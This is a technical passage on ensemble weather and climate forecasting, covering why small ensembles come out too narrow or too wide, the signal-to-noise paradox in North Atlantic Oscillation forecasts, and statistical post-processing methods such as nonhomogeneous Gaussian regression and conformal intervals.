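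A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of the forecast error variance B, and on average this noise makes the updated ensemble too narrow. Suppose there are ten members and the true values of B and the observation error variance R are both 1, so the error variance should be 0.5 after the update. The formula for the updated variance, BR/(B + R), is curved, so overestimating B raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it, and the members' variance averages only 0.47. The noisy estimate of B also gives the forecast and the observation the wrong weights, which raises the actual error variance to 0.53. After one update, the ensemble's variance is already about 10% too small.

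The larger loss comes from false correlations. A weather observation also changes variables that nobody measured, in proportion to their correlation with the measured one across the members. Two unrelated variables should have zero correlation, but the correlation estimated from ten members is rarely zero, and its square averages 1/9. In the same example, an unrelated observation therefore reduces a variable's variance across the members by about 5%, as if it had provided information. It also adds noise, which increases the actual error variance by about 5%. Twenty unrelated observations would reduce the members' variance by about 60%.

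A filter that uses a narrow ensemble gives new observations too little weight. If the members' variance is 0.1 while the true forecast error variance and the observation error variance are both 1, the filter gives an observation a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.5. After the update, the true error variance is 0.83, but the members' variance is 0.09. If this continues, the filter may follow its own forecasts with little correction from observations, which is called filter divergence.

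Forecasters commonly use two methods, inflation and localization, to keep ensembles from becoming too narrow. Inflation multiplies every member's distance from the ensemble mean by a factor slightly above 1, usually in every round. In the example with one observation, a factor of about 1.06 would restore the match between spread and error. Localization reduces or removes the effect of observations on distant variables, where a correlation is likely to be false.

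### What happens without these defences

Spence, Butler and Dawson (2026), in *A Data-Consistent Approach to Ensemble Filtering*, tested ten-member filters without inflation or localization. They used the Lorenz-96 model, a standard chaotic test system in which 40 variables on a ring influence their neighbours. The filters received noisy measurements of every second variable.

Spence and colleagues ran the four standard filters on the same 100 simulated histories, each with 1,000 groups of observations, and ignored the first 40 groups to let the filters settle. Two filters added random noise to the observations for each member, as ECMWF does in its data assimilation, and two adjusted the members without random noise. One filter of each type used the observations as they arrived, and the other used them in groups of five.

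The range of a calibrated ten-member ensemble should contain the truth 82% of the time, but the four filters' ranges contained it only 7.6% to 13.3% of the time. The filters' spread was 0.07 to 0.11 times their error, and most of the spread disappeared within the first ten groups. That ratio fits the low coverage, since with normal errors, the range of a ten-member ensemble whose spread is a tenth of its error should contain the truth about 12% of the time. The truth fell above and below the ranges about equally often, so a constant bias was not the cause.

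The filters also lost accuracy, with a typical error between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 3.6 for always predicting the long-run average. Random noise and the timing of the observations had little effect on the loss of spread.

Spence and colleagues also tested a new filter that corrects the members only along the one direction in which their predicted observations differ most, which limits the number of false corrections a small ensemble can make. The ensemble's range contained the truth 74.3% of the time, and its ratio of spread to error was 0.82. But its typical error was still 3.8, slightly worse than always predicting the average.

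The standard filters did better with more members. With 25 members, the noise-free filter that used observations as they arrived was more accurate than the long-run average and about as accurate as the new filter. The experiment therefore shows how badly a small ensemble can fail when nothing keeps its spread from shrinking. It is weaker evidence about working systems, which use inflation and localization.

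Inflation has to match the loss of spread, which differs from place to place. Where observations are few, the ensemble loses little spread, but a uniform factor still widens it in every round. Ten rounds at a factor of 1.06 with no observations would make the spread 1.8 times as large, in addition to any growth from the weather itself.

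## Why do ensembles come out too wide?

Inflating the members by the same factor everywhere can make an ensemble too wide. The way forecasters draw the parameters can also make it too wide, and the ten-point line from section 2 shows how large that effect can be.

### Drawing linked parameters separately

Fitting software usually describes a line by its slope and its intercept, the height at t = 0. For the ten points, the standard errors are 0.11 for the slope and 0.68 for the intercept. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.89, because a steeper line through the same points has to start lower. A forecaster who uses only the standard errors and draws each parameter independently ignores this correlation. Some members then combine a high intercept with a steep slope, and their lines pass well above most of the data.

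The parameter variance of the forecast for time t is

Var(intercept) + t² × Var(slope) + 2t × Cov(intercept, slope)

At t = 15 this is 0.467 + 2.727 − 2.000 = 1.194. Drawing the parameters separately removes the last term, so the variance rises to 3.19. With outcome noise included, the spread is 2.05 instead of 1.48. The nominal 90% interval then runs from 6.1 to 12.9 and covers about 98% of outcomes.

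Separate draws can also make a forecast too narrow. If the forecaster extends the line backwards to t = −4, the covariance term is positive, and leaving it out cuts the parameter variance from 1.19 to 0.66. The 90% interval then covers only about 85% of outcomes. Drawing the two parameters jointly avoids both errors, and so does measuring time from the middle of the data, as in section 2.

### Ranges that the data never narrow

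Sometimes the parameter ranges come from experts or from convention, and nobody checks how well each member fits the data. Suppose the forecaster draws the height of the line from the fit, but treats every slope from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The spread at t = 15 is then 2.9, about twice what it should be, and the 90% interval runs from 4.9 to 14.1.

Many of these members fit the ten measurements poorly. A slope of 0 or 1 raises the sum of squared gaps by 20.6 (82.5 × 0.5²), which makes the data about 30,000 times less probable than under the best fit. The usual remedy is to weight each member by exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the increase in that sum. This is Bayes' rule with a flat prior, and it brings the spread back to 1.48. Without the weights, even a thousand more measurements would not narrow the ensemble.

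Weighting reduces the effective size of the ensemble, which matters when each run takes a lot of computing time. In this example, the effective size is about 39% of the number of members. If the data narrowed six parameters by this much each, it would be 0.39⁶, or 0.4%, so 1,000 weighted runs would be equivalent to about four unweighted ones.

### Counting the same error twice

A forecaster who refits the line to perturbed data and then draws parameters around each refit counts the same data noise twice. The parameter variance at t = 15 doubles to 2.39, the spread rises to 1.84, and the 90% interval covers about 96% of outcomes. Estimating the outcome noise from past forecast errors also makes the ensemble too wide, because those errors already include the parameter error and the parameter draws add it again.

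Forecasters can also enlarge one source of spread to make up for another that is missing. Suppose a starting error of 0.5°C grows to 2.0°C by day five, and model error adds an independent 1.5°C, for a total of 2.5°C. An ensemble that perturbs only the starting state has a spread of 2.0°C on day five. Making the starting perturbations 25% larger raises that spread to the correct 2.5°C, but leaves the ensemble 25% too wide at the start.

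Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, found that in the first days the members of ECMWF's ensemble scattered too widely for the main pressure patterns over the North Atlantic and North Pacific, but too little for the stratospheric winds around the Arctic. But an early excess does not prove that the starting perturbations were enlarged. Bonev and colleagues found FourCastNet 3 slightly too wide for its first 24 hours, and its spread comes from random input maps.

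### The signal-to-noise paradox

Excess spread is harder to see when the members respond too weakly to something predictable. Seasonal forecasters predict averages over weeks or months, long after the details of the weather have become unpredictable. Part of the outcome is still predictable because slow influences such as ocean temperatures shift the odds. Forecasters call this part the signal and the rest the noise. Each member contains the model's signal plus its own noise, and averaging many members removes most of the noise.

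If an ensemble is calibrated, the outcome behaves like one more member. The ensemble mean should therefore correlate with the outcome about as well as it does with a member left out of the mean. In many seasonal and decadal forecasts it correlates better with the outcome, so the model seems to predict the real world better than it predicts itself. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox and measure it with the ratio of predictable components (RPC):

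RPC = r(mean, outcome) / r(mean, member)

Here r is a correlation over many forecasts. A calibrated ensemble has an RPC of 1.

A signal that is too weak in the model raises the RPC. In a simple example, the outcome and each member have a variance of 1. The real signal has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the model reproduces it at about two-thirds of its strength, 0.31. With a large ensemble, the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.46 with the outcome and 0.31 with a member, so the RPC is 1.5.

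The spread is √(1 − 0.31²), or 0.95, and the typical error of the ensemble mean is √(0.15² + 1 − 0.46²), or 0.90. The best correction would multiply the ensemble mean by 1.5 and cut the spread to 0.89. The ensemble is therefore only about 7% too wide, but its mean varies too little from winter to winter.

### Estimating the ratio

Real ensembles are finite, so some noise remains in the ensemble mean and lowers both correlations. Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, compares the formulas in use for the RPC. The original 2014 formula estimates the model's signal from the variance of the ensemble mean, which the remaining noise inflates. By Roberts's formulas, for 10 members with a true RPC of 1.5 and a signal of 0.31, the 2014 formula would give an RPC of 0.77 and a 2022 version would give 1.08.

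Another common version correlates the outcome with the mean of all members, but each member with the mean of the others. Because the second mean has one member fewer, the RPC comes out too high, by about 3% in this example. Ensemble size is thus more likely to have hidden the paradox than to have created it.

A short record can make a calibrated ensemble look too wide. Roberts and Vitart simulated a perfectly calibrated 100-member ensemble with a true correlation of 0.2. The ratio of predictable components (RPC) exceeded 1.5 by chance 30 to 35% of the time with 30 cases, and about 5% of the time with 300. The risk is much smaller if the true correlation is 0.5.

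### Results for the North Atlantic

Most of the evidence concerns the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland. It influences European winters more than any other pattern, and a large difference usually brings mild, wet weather to northern Europe.

Comer, Scaife and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal Predictions of the Winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, combined several sets of Met Office forecasts into an ensemble of 132 members for each of 23 winters. O'Reilly (2025), in *Signal-to-noise errors in early winter Euro-Atlantic predictions*, tested 16 forecasting systems' November and December predictions of the East Atlantic pattern, the region's second most important pattern. Roberts and Vitart used ECMWF forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation averaged over days 16 to 45.

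| Forecasts | Members | Cases | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter NAO, Comer and colleagues | 132 | 23 winters | About 1.5 |
| East Atlantic pattern, O'Reilly | 10 to 42 in each of 16 systems | 24 winters | Above 1 in nearly all systems |
| NAO on days 16–45, Roberts and Vitart | 100 | 80 start dates, 2001–2020 | About 1.5 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.9) |
| The same, longer record | 10 | 3,120 start dates, 1959–2023 | About 1 |

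Comer and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large ensemble would have a correlation of 0.46 with the real NAO, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.77. The model's predictable component was 0.31, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.37. When they resampled the winters, the predictable component exceeded the correlation in 21% of samples, so the full record is not enough to tell whether the model's signal is too weak.

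They found clearer evidence in the 11 winters with the strongest El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cold phases of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific. The correlation with the real NAO was 0.72 in those winters, and the ensemble showed no skill in the 11 most neutral ones. The model's predictable component was too small in more than 99% of resamples of the El Niño and La Niña winters. That percentage is probably too high, because Roberts and Vitart found that resampling fewer than about 50 cases makes intervals for the RPC too narrow.

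### Too little signal or too much noise?

An RPC above 1 can mean that the model's signal is too weak or that its noise is too strong. Comer and colleagues tested both possibilities against the real variability of the NAO. In the model, the signal had a standard deviation of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), the noise 7.5 hPa and the total 7.9 hPa. Matching the observed correlation would require either strengthening the signal to 3.9 hPa, which raises the total to 8.5 hPa, or reducing the noise to 4.9 hPa, which lowers the total to 5.5 hPa. The observed total was consistent with 8.5 hPa and far above 5.5 hPa.

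The problem therefore seems to be in the signal. If the real signal is 3.9 hPa and the real noise is 7.5 hPa, the ensemble's spread of 7.5 hPa almost equals the typical error of 7.6 hPa. The ensemble is then hardly too wide, but its forecasts still stay too close to an average winter.

The reference data affect this conclusion. The 2014 study that introduced the RPC used an older pressure record, HadSLP, and its correction both strengthened the signal and reduced the noise. Comer and colleagues found that the NAO's standard deviation is about 1 hPa lower in HadSLP than in ERA5, which partly explains why the earlier study reduced the noise. When they repeated their test with the higher correlation from that study, strengthening the signal alone gave a total variability above the HadSLP value, but not significantly. The choice of record changes how much noise the model seems to have, but the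 model's signal is weak with either record.

### Weak models or a short record?

O'Reilly traces the weak signal to the models' response to El Niño. Each system's forecasts of the East Atlantic pattern had a correlation with tropical Pacific temperatures of between 0.1 and 0.4. The real pattern had a correlation of 0.57 over the same 24 winters and 0.44 over 71 winters. If El Niño is the only source of skill, the RPC should be about

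RPC ≈ observed response / model response

so a model with a response of 0.2 should have an RPC of 2.9 by the short record and 2.2 by the long one. Systems with weaker responses did have higher RPCs (r = −0.76). The 16 systems come from only eight forecasting centres, though, and this correlation would appear even if the real response had been strong by chance in those 24 winters. The comparison with 71 winters is better evidence, because ten of the 16 systems had responses below 0.25, about two standard errors under the long-record value.

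The models reproduced El Niño's effect on the Pacific jet stream, the band of strong winds high over the ocean. But the Pacific jet's effect on the Atlantic was too weak in all of them. Models whose Atlantic jet lay too far south tended to have the weakest responses.

Other model faults could weaken the signal or strengthen the noise. Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts*, report on a workshop that discussed several of them. Passing storms may do too little in the models to sustain large pressure patterns, a process that depends on resolution. Models may also hold too loosely to the few preferred patterns that the atmosphere tends to settle into, an idea from *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019). The members would then scatter too much around each pattern, making the noise too strong. Comer and colleagues' result is evidence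 that this explanation isn't needed, since a stronger signal alone would be enough. Kolstad (2026), in *Deficient ocean–atmosphere feedbacks constrain seasonal NAO prediction*, suggests that models poorly represent the exchange between the Atlantic and the air above it, which would limit their skill.

GenCast, which learned from past weather instead of using hand-written formulas, has the same problem. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (2025), two versions reached correlations of 0.37 and 0.42 with the NAO over 20 years, compared with 0.25 for ECMWF's seasonal system. All three underestimated how much the NAO varies. The hand-written formulas are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, although chance could have affected all three results over such a short period.

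The strongest evidence for chance is Roberts and Vitart's longer record, in which the RPC fell to about 1 with 3,120 start dates. A fault in the model should have become clearer with more dates. The longer record used a coarser model, but resolution does not explain the difference, because 100 members of that model gave nearly the same results as the finer one on the original 80 dates.

Weisheimer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in seasonal forecasts covering 110 years. The RPC was above 1 in parts of the North Atlantic in the late twentieth century, but not in the early or middle decades. A few extreme winters produced most of the effect.

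A weak response could still be present in the earlier decades. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox for Interannual Surface Atmospheric Temperature Predictions* shows that the larger the model error, the weaker the model's signal must be for the paradox to appear. Early forecasts start from fewer observations, which could lower their correlation with the outcome and hide the weak response. Forecasts of days 16 to 45 may also differ from forecasts of a whole winter.

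The response to El Niño is probably too weak, and the ratios of 1.5 or more found in recent decades are probably too high by chance. O'Reilly's formula gives expected RPCs 23% lower when it uses the response measured over 71 winters instead of 24.

Researchers often test forecasts for several years ahead by joining forecasts that started in different years into one series. Donat, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A perfect-model perspective on the signal-to-noise paradox*, point out that successive years in the real climate are related, and that joining separate forecasts breaks this relation. They link the paradox partly to this practice, so model faults may not explain all of it.

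### What excess width costs

An ensemble that is too wide makes people prepare for outcomes that are less likely than they appear. If the ten-point line predicted demand and planners provided for the 95th percentile, drawing the intercept and slope separately would make them provide for 12.9 instead of 11.9. Their safety margin above the best forecast would be 38% larger than necessary.

Seasonal forecasts that are too cautious can also lead people not to act. The table gives the NAO probabilities from the simple model, with an RPC of 1.5, for a winter whose signal is two standard deviations above normal.

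| NAO that winter | Average winter | Ensemble | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the highest fifth | 20% | 41% | 54% |
| In the lowest fifth | 20% | 6% | 2% |

An energy company that acts only when the chance exceeds 50% would do nothing, although it should act.

The problem may be worse in the cold winters that a low NAO brings to northern Europe. Weisheimer and colleagues cite a study that found the missing signal mainly in the blocked pattern that goes with a low NAO. In Comer and colleagues' forecasts, the members spread more widely in winters with a low predicted NAO, and the ensemble had no skill in identifying the lowest fifth of winters.

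A weak signal also takes more members to detect. In the simple model, 50 members forecast only as well as 20 would if the signal had the right strength. The gap is much larger for multi-year forecasts. *North Atlantic climate far more predictable than models imply*, which tested predictions of the past six decades, found the signal too weak by a factor of about ten. The number of members needed grows with the square of that factor, so skilful forecasts need about 100 times as many members as they would with a perfect model.

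The same error affects climate studies that use ensembles. Smith (2020) warns that estimates of how much climate change has altered the odds of an extreme event will be inaccurate around the North Atlantic. Estimates of unpredictable natural variation in the coming decades may also be too large. *Why does the signal-to-noise paradox exist in seasonal climate predictability?* (Yashas, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in the tropics and subtropics. Real forecasts sometimes do better than the supposed limit of predictability, which researchers estimate by testing how well a model predicts its own members.

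### Why excess width often goes unnoticed

People notice when an outcome falls outside the forecast range, but they are less likely to notice when the range is too wide. Too much spread is also harder to detect statistically than too little. Out of 50 independent outcomes, a calibrated 90% interval should miss about 5, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If the spread is too small by a factor of 1.38, the interval misses about 12, which is more than three standard deviations above 5. If the spread is too large by the same factor, as with the separately drawn slope and intercept, it misses about one, which is less than two standard deviations below 5.

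A constant bias can hide excess spread. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 2.5°C when the right spread is 2.0°C. If the ensemble is also 1.5°C too warm, its spread will match its error. Dirkson and Buehner note that forecasting centres often rely only on comparing spread with error when they tune and monitor their ensembles.

That comparison is especially poor at detecting the signal-to-noise paradox. In the simple model, the ratio of spread to error is 1.06, but with 23 winters its standard error is about 15%. It would take several hundred winters to distinguish 1.06 from 1.

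## How is a miscalibrated ensemble corrected?

Forecasters can correct a miscalibrated ensemble by retuning the perturbations or by correcting the finished forecasts. ECMWF, for example, narrowed the range of its surface-drag perturbations in 2026. Retuning keeps all the variables in a member physically consistent and helps data assimilation, which uses the ensemble's spread to weight new observations. But each trial requires many new forecasts, and a forecaster who misdiagnoses the problem may add spread where the members already vary too much.

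Meteorologists call it post-processing when they correct a model's output without changing the model. The forecaster uses an archive of past forecasts and outcomes to estimate how the two were related, then applies that relation to today's forecast. The insurance remedies in section 7 work the same way. The calculation takes far less computing time than running the ensemble.

### Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression

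The most widely used method replaces the members with a normal distribution:

mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) introduced ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. The method is also called nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression because its variance changes from one forecast to the next, whereas an ordinary regression on the ensemble mean would give every forecast the same variance.

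The coefficient a removes a constant bias, and b stretches or shrinks the ensemble mean's departures from normal. The values of c and d depend on how past errors were related to the spread:

| c | d | Corrected spread when the ensemble's is 1°C | Corrected spread when it is 2°C | Pattern in the past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0°C | 2.0°C | The spread was already right |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0°C | 2.6°C | Errors grew with the spread as they should, but the ensemble lacked a constant source of error |
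| 0 | 4 | 2.0°C | 4.0°C | The spread was always half of what it should have been |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | Errors were no larger on days with a large spread |

If d is near 0, the spread doesn't show how the error varies from case to case, and the forecaster could use the average past error instead. A value near 1 means that differences in ensemble variance between days match differences in squared error. Small ensembles lower d even when they are calibrated, just as they flatten the slope of error against spread.

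The coefficient b can correct an ensemble that forecasters would otherwise misdiagnose. In Dirkson and Buehner's example where every member varies twice as much as the outcome, the regression gives b = 0.5, which correctly halves the ensemble mean's departures from normal.

Gneiting, Raftery and their co-authors choose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over the training period. They tested the method on 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, using a five-member ensemble and the previous 40 days as training data. For air pressure, the typical error was 9% smaller than after a simple bias correction. The range of a five-member ensemble has a nominal two-thirds probability of containing the outcome. The corrected two-thirds interval was narrower than that range in about 28% of the pressure forecasts. In one forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia,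 the members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the corrected interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 and contained the outcome.

### A worked correction

Suppose an ensemble's past forecasts were 1°C too warm on average and had too little spread, and the fitted coefficients are a = −1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 3. If today's members have a mean of 20°C and a spread of 1°C, the corrected forecast has a mean of −1 + 1 × 20 = 19°C and a variance of 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, so its spread is 2°C.

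For a normal forecast with mean μ and spread σ, the CRPS is

σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], where z = (y − μ)/σ

Here y is the outcome, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. If the observed temperature is 17°C, z is −3 for the raw forecast and −1 for the corrected one.

| | Raw forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS if the outcome is 17°C | 2.44°C | 1.20°C |
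| CRPS if the outcome is 20°C | 0.23°C | 0.66°C |
| Average CRPS over many such days | 1.40°C | 1.13°C |
| Coverage of the nominal 90% interval | 53% | 90% |

The correction makes the score worse on days when the raw forecast is right. The averages hold only if the outcome follows the corrected distribution. Removing the bias alone would lower the average score to 1.22°C, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from moving the centre and one-third from widening the spread.

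### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging keeps the members separate. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, place a normal distribution around each member's bias-corrected forecast and add them up:

p(y) = Σ wₖ × N(aₖ + bₖfₖ, σ²)

Here fₖ is the forecast of member k, and the weight wₖ is the estimated probability that member k is the best, based on its forecasts in the training period. The predictive variance is the weighted variance of the corrected members plus σ². The raw spread covers only the first term, so an ensemble can have larger errors on days with more spread and still be too narrow.

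Unlike a single normal distribution, the mixture can have two peaks when the members form two groups. However, its variance is less flexible than the regression's. With equal weights and b = 1, it is the same as the regression's variance with c = σ² and d close to 1, so the mixture cannot narrow an ensemble that is too wide.

Raftery and colleagues used the same Pacific Northwest ensemble. The range of its five members should contain two-thirds of outcomes, but it contained only 29% of the temperatures. After correction, the forecasts were much better calibrated, and their 90% intervals were on average 66% shorter than intervals based on past weather alone. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) reports that the two methods tend to perform equally well and that weather services mostly use the simpler regression.

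### Member-by-member adjustment

A forecaster can also move each member and keep the result as an ensemble:

corrected member = a + b × ensemble mean + γ × (member − ensemble mean)

The factor γ (gamma) multiplies each member's distance from the ensemble mean, much as inflation does in a filter, but it is applied after the forecast has finished. Schulz and Lerch set γ = g + h/δ, where δ is the average distance between members. The corrected average distance is gδ + h, so g scales the existing spread and h adds a constant amount. In the worked example γ is 2, and members at 19, 20 and 21°C move to 17, 19 and 21°C, which doubles their spacing and lowers their mean by 1°C.

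As long as γ is positive, the warmest member at each place and hour is still the warmest after the adjustment. The adjusted members therefore keep the relations between places, times and variables that the weather model produced.

### Conformal intervals

Unlike the regression, conformal prediction does not assume a normal distribution or another named shape. Suppose a forecaster has 99 past 90% intervals and works out how much wider each should have been to just reach the outcome, using a negative number if it could have been narrower. The forecaster then widens today's interval by the 90th smallest of these numbers. If today's case is exchangeable with the past ones, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the widened interval has a 90% probability of containing the outcome.

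Weather forecasts break this assumption when the season changes or the weather service upgrades its model. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, therefore use a version that keeps adjusting the width. It adds padding to both ends of the interval and updates the padding after each outcome:

new padding = old padding + η × (miss − 0.1)

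Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and η (eta) sets the step size. If η is 0.5°C, a miss adds 0.45°C to each end and a hit removes 0.05°C, so one miss balances nine hits. Over T forecasts, the miss rate equals 10% plus the total change in padding divided by ηT. That second term shrinks towards zero as T grows if the padding stays within bounds, which it does when the outcomes are bounded.

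Asch and colleagues applied this to five-day forecasts of temperature and precipitation for 2022 to 2024 from GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS ENS and Google's NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with learned components. The raw intervals were mostly too narrow. With the correction, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point after about a month, while the CRPS hardly changed.

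The guarantee applies to the average over time, not to particular kinds of day. On days when temperature or precipitation was above the 95th percentile for the place and date, coverage improved but still fell short of 90%, and the improvement for precipitation was marginal.

### What the corrections gain

*The EUPPBench postprocessing benchmark dataset v1.0* (Demaeyer, Bhend and colleagues, 2023) compares eight methods on ECMWF temperature forecasts up to five days ahead at 234 stations in and around central Europe. The methods were trained on forecasts that ECMWF had rerun for past dates and tested on the forecasts of 2017 and 2018. They reduced the CRPS by up to 50% at short range and by 10 to 40% on day five, and improved forecasts more in the mountains than on flat land. Most methods, including the regression and member-by-member adjustment, did about equally well. A neural network did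 best, particularly at high altitude.

Neural networks improve forecasts most when they can use more than the forecast of the variable being corrected. Schulz and Lerch tested eight correction methods on forecasts of wind gusts up to 21 hours ahead at 175 German stations, using data from 2010–2015 for training and 2016 for testing. Every method gave calibrated forecasts, but the networks, which also received other weather variables and information about each station, were significantly more accurate.

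Some gains from neural networks may not be real. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) shows that the apparent improvement from a network trained on nine-member forecasts could be misleading at weeks two to six. The fair CRPS assumes that members are independent draws, and a network that adjusts each member using the others breaks this assumption. With two members, the fair score is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. A network could therefore get an excellent score by placing one member far too low and the other far too high.

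Learned weather models need these corrections too. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its learned one, AIFS ENS, on wind speed at 9,246 stations, 1 to 15 days ahead. They fitted the corrections to the previous 60 days and tested them from 13 September to 30 November 2025. Both raw ensembles were strongly under-dispersed and scored worse than a baseline that used each station's last 50 measurements as the forecast. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference in scale between a station and a grid box. After correction, both ensembles beat the baseline significantly up to day 11. The raw learned ensemble had a CRPS about 4% higher (worse) than the physics-based one. After correction with the regression, that gap was significant only for the first four days and on day 15.

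In other tests, correction improved learned models just as much. *Xaurora* (2026), a learned ensemble, had too little spread at short range, where rescaling its members improved the CRPS for temperature by up to 15%. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) ran the Australian weather service's existing correction system on ECMWF's single learned forecast without changing any settings, and accuracy improved about as much as it did for traditional forecasts.

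### When past errors are a poor guide

Every output correction relies on future errors resembling past ones. A long training period gives stable coefficients but may include other seasons or an older version of the model, while a short one adapts quickly but leaves few cases. Kocsis and Baran found that a 30-day window gave unstable results beyond day ten. Schulz and Lerch fitted a separate regression for each calendar month, using data from that month and the adjacent months in all the training years.

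A model upgrade can make the archive misleading. After the change to surface drag in May 2026, for example, a regression fitted to the older, wider wind ensemble would have made the new forecasts too narrow. To avoid this, ECMWF reruns its current model for the same calendar dates in the past 20 years. The reruns that Demaeyer and colleagues used had only 11 members, compared with 51 in the daily forecast, so a regression fitted to them is likely to set d too low.

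### Record heat

Extremes are hard to correct because the training data contain few of them. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (Wang, Zhang and Hou, 2026) applied the regression to forecasts of daily maximum temperature over land in 2022, one to seven days ahead. It then compared how often the forecasts predicted temperatures above the 1979–2017 record for the place and month with how often such temperatures occurred.

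| Ensemble | CRPS, raw | CRPS, corrected | Record heat, forecast frequency divided by actual: raw | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.96°C | 0.69°C | 0.37 | 1.97 |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 1.02°C | 0.82°C | 1.09 | 2.81 |

The correction improved the two ensembles' overall scores by 29% and 20%, but afterwards both forecast record heat two to three times too often. They forecast temperatures a full standard deviation above the record 6.7 and 12.5 times too often. These factors are uncertain because only 654 of 13.7 million cases were that hot.

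Wang and colleagues did not establish whether the centre, the variance or the normal shape caused the error. The training data could hardly have prevented it. Each fit used at most 540 cases, from 60 start dates and up to nine neighbouring grid cells, and at the observed rate these would include fewer than two records. The CRPS also gives records very little weight.

They had more success with a correction for the record alone. They pooled all land cells over the previous 60 start dates, compared each forecast probability with how often a record followed, and adjusted the new probabilities to match. This lowered the ratio for WeatherNext 2 from 1.97 to 0.97. The adjustment applies to only one threshold, so a user interested in another temperature would need a separate adjustment.

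### Restoring the links between variables

The regression and conformal prediction usually treat each place, variable and forecast range separately. Suppose two towns each have a corrected spread of 2°C, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average temperature should then have a spread of 1.9°C. If the forecaster draws the towns' temperatures independently, the spread of the average is 1.4°C, and a nominal 90% interval contains the outcome only 78% of the time. An energy company that needs to forecast total heating demand would therefore get a forecast that is too narrow, even though each town's forecast is calibrated.

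Ensemble copula coupling uses the raw ensemble to restore the relationship between the towns' temperatures, which is lost when each town is corrected separately. For each town, the forecaster takes as many evenly spaced percentiles of the corrected forecast as there are members, and assigns them to the members in the order of their raw temperatures. Suppose three raw members forecast 12, 10 and 11°C in one town and 10, 8 and 9°C in the other. The corrected percentiles are 8, 11 and 14°C for the first town and 6, 9 and 12°C for the second. The first member was the warmest in both towns, so it receives 14 and 12°C. The second receives 8 and 6°C, and the third 11 and 9°C.

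*Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) demonstrates this on ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. Correcting each site separately removed nearly all the correlation between sites, and reordering the values restored it without changing the forecast for any one site. The Schaake shuffle also reorders the values, but it takes the order from past weather. The forecaster picks as many past dates as there are members and ranks each town's observed temperatures on those dates.

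Ensemble copula coupling reproduces any wrong correlation in the raw ensemble, while the Schaake shuffle uses correlations from past dates that may not suit today's weather. Conformal prediction does not keep correlations, because it produces intervals instead of members. Asch and colleagues note that forecasters could restore the correlations with methods like the first two, but would lose conformal prediction's coverage guarantee.

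## What does spread mean in climate projections that cannot yet be checked?

Every correction in the previous section needs an archive of past forecasts and their outcomes, which climate scientists don't have for projections of the coming century's warming. They can compare their models with past climate, but the rise in carbon dioxide over the period of good measurements falls well short of a doubling, so a model can match the past and still respond wrongly to a larger rise.

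### Two early ensembles

For the 2004 ensemble mentioned in section 1, Murphy and colleagues at the Met Office joined an atmospheric model with about 100 parameters to a simplified ocean, a single layer of water whose currents don't change. Such a model settles into a new climate within a few decades, which saves computing time. They changed 29 parameters, which control clouds, rain, radiation and other processes too small for the model's grid. Experts gave a lowest, a middle and a highest value for most of them. Changing the parameters one at a time produced 53 versions of the model, and the team ran each with present-day and with doubled carbon dioxide.

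To estimate what would happen if many parameters changed at once, they assumed that the effects of changing each one separately add up. They drew four million random combinations of parameter values, treating every value within the experts' ranges as equally likely, and calculated the climate sensitivity of each combination, which is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The 5–95% range was 1.9 to 5.3°C, with a median of 2.9°C.

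In *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases*, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005) ran such combinations directly instead of adding up separate effects. Their project, climateprediction.net, used idle time on volunteers' personal computers. They varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain in nearly the same model. Five had three possible values and one had two, giving 486 combinations. Each simulation covered 45 years: 15 to calibrate the ocean, 15 with present-day carbon dioxide and 15 with twice as much.

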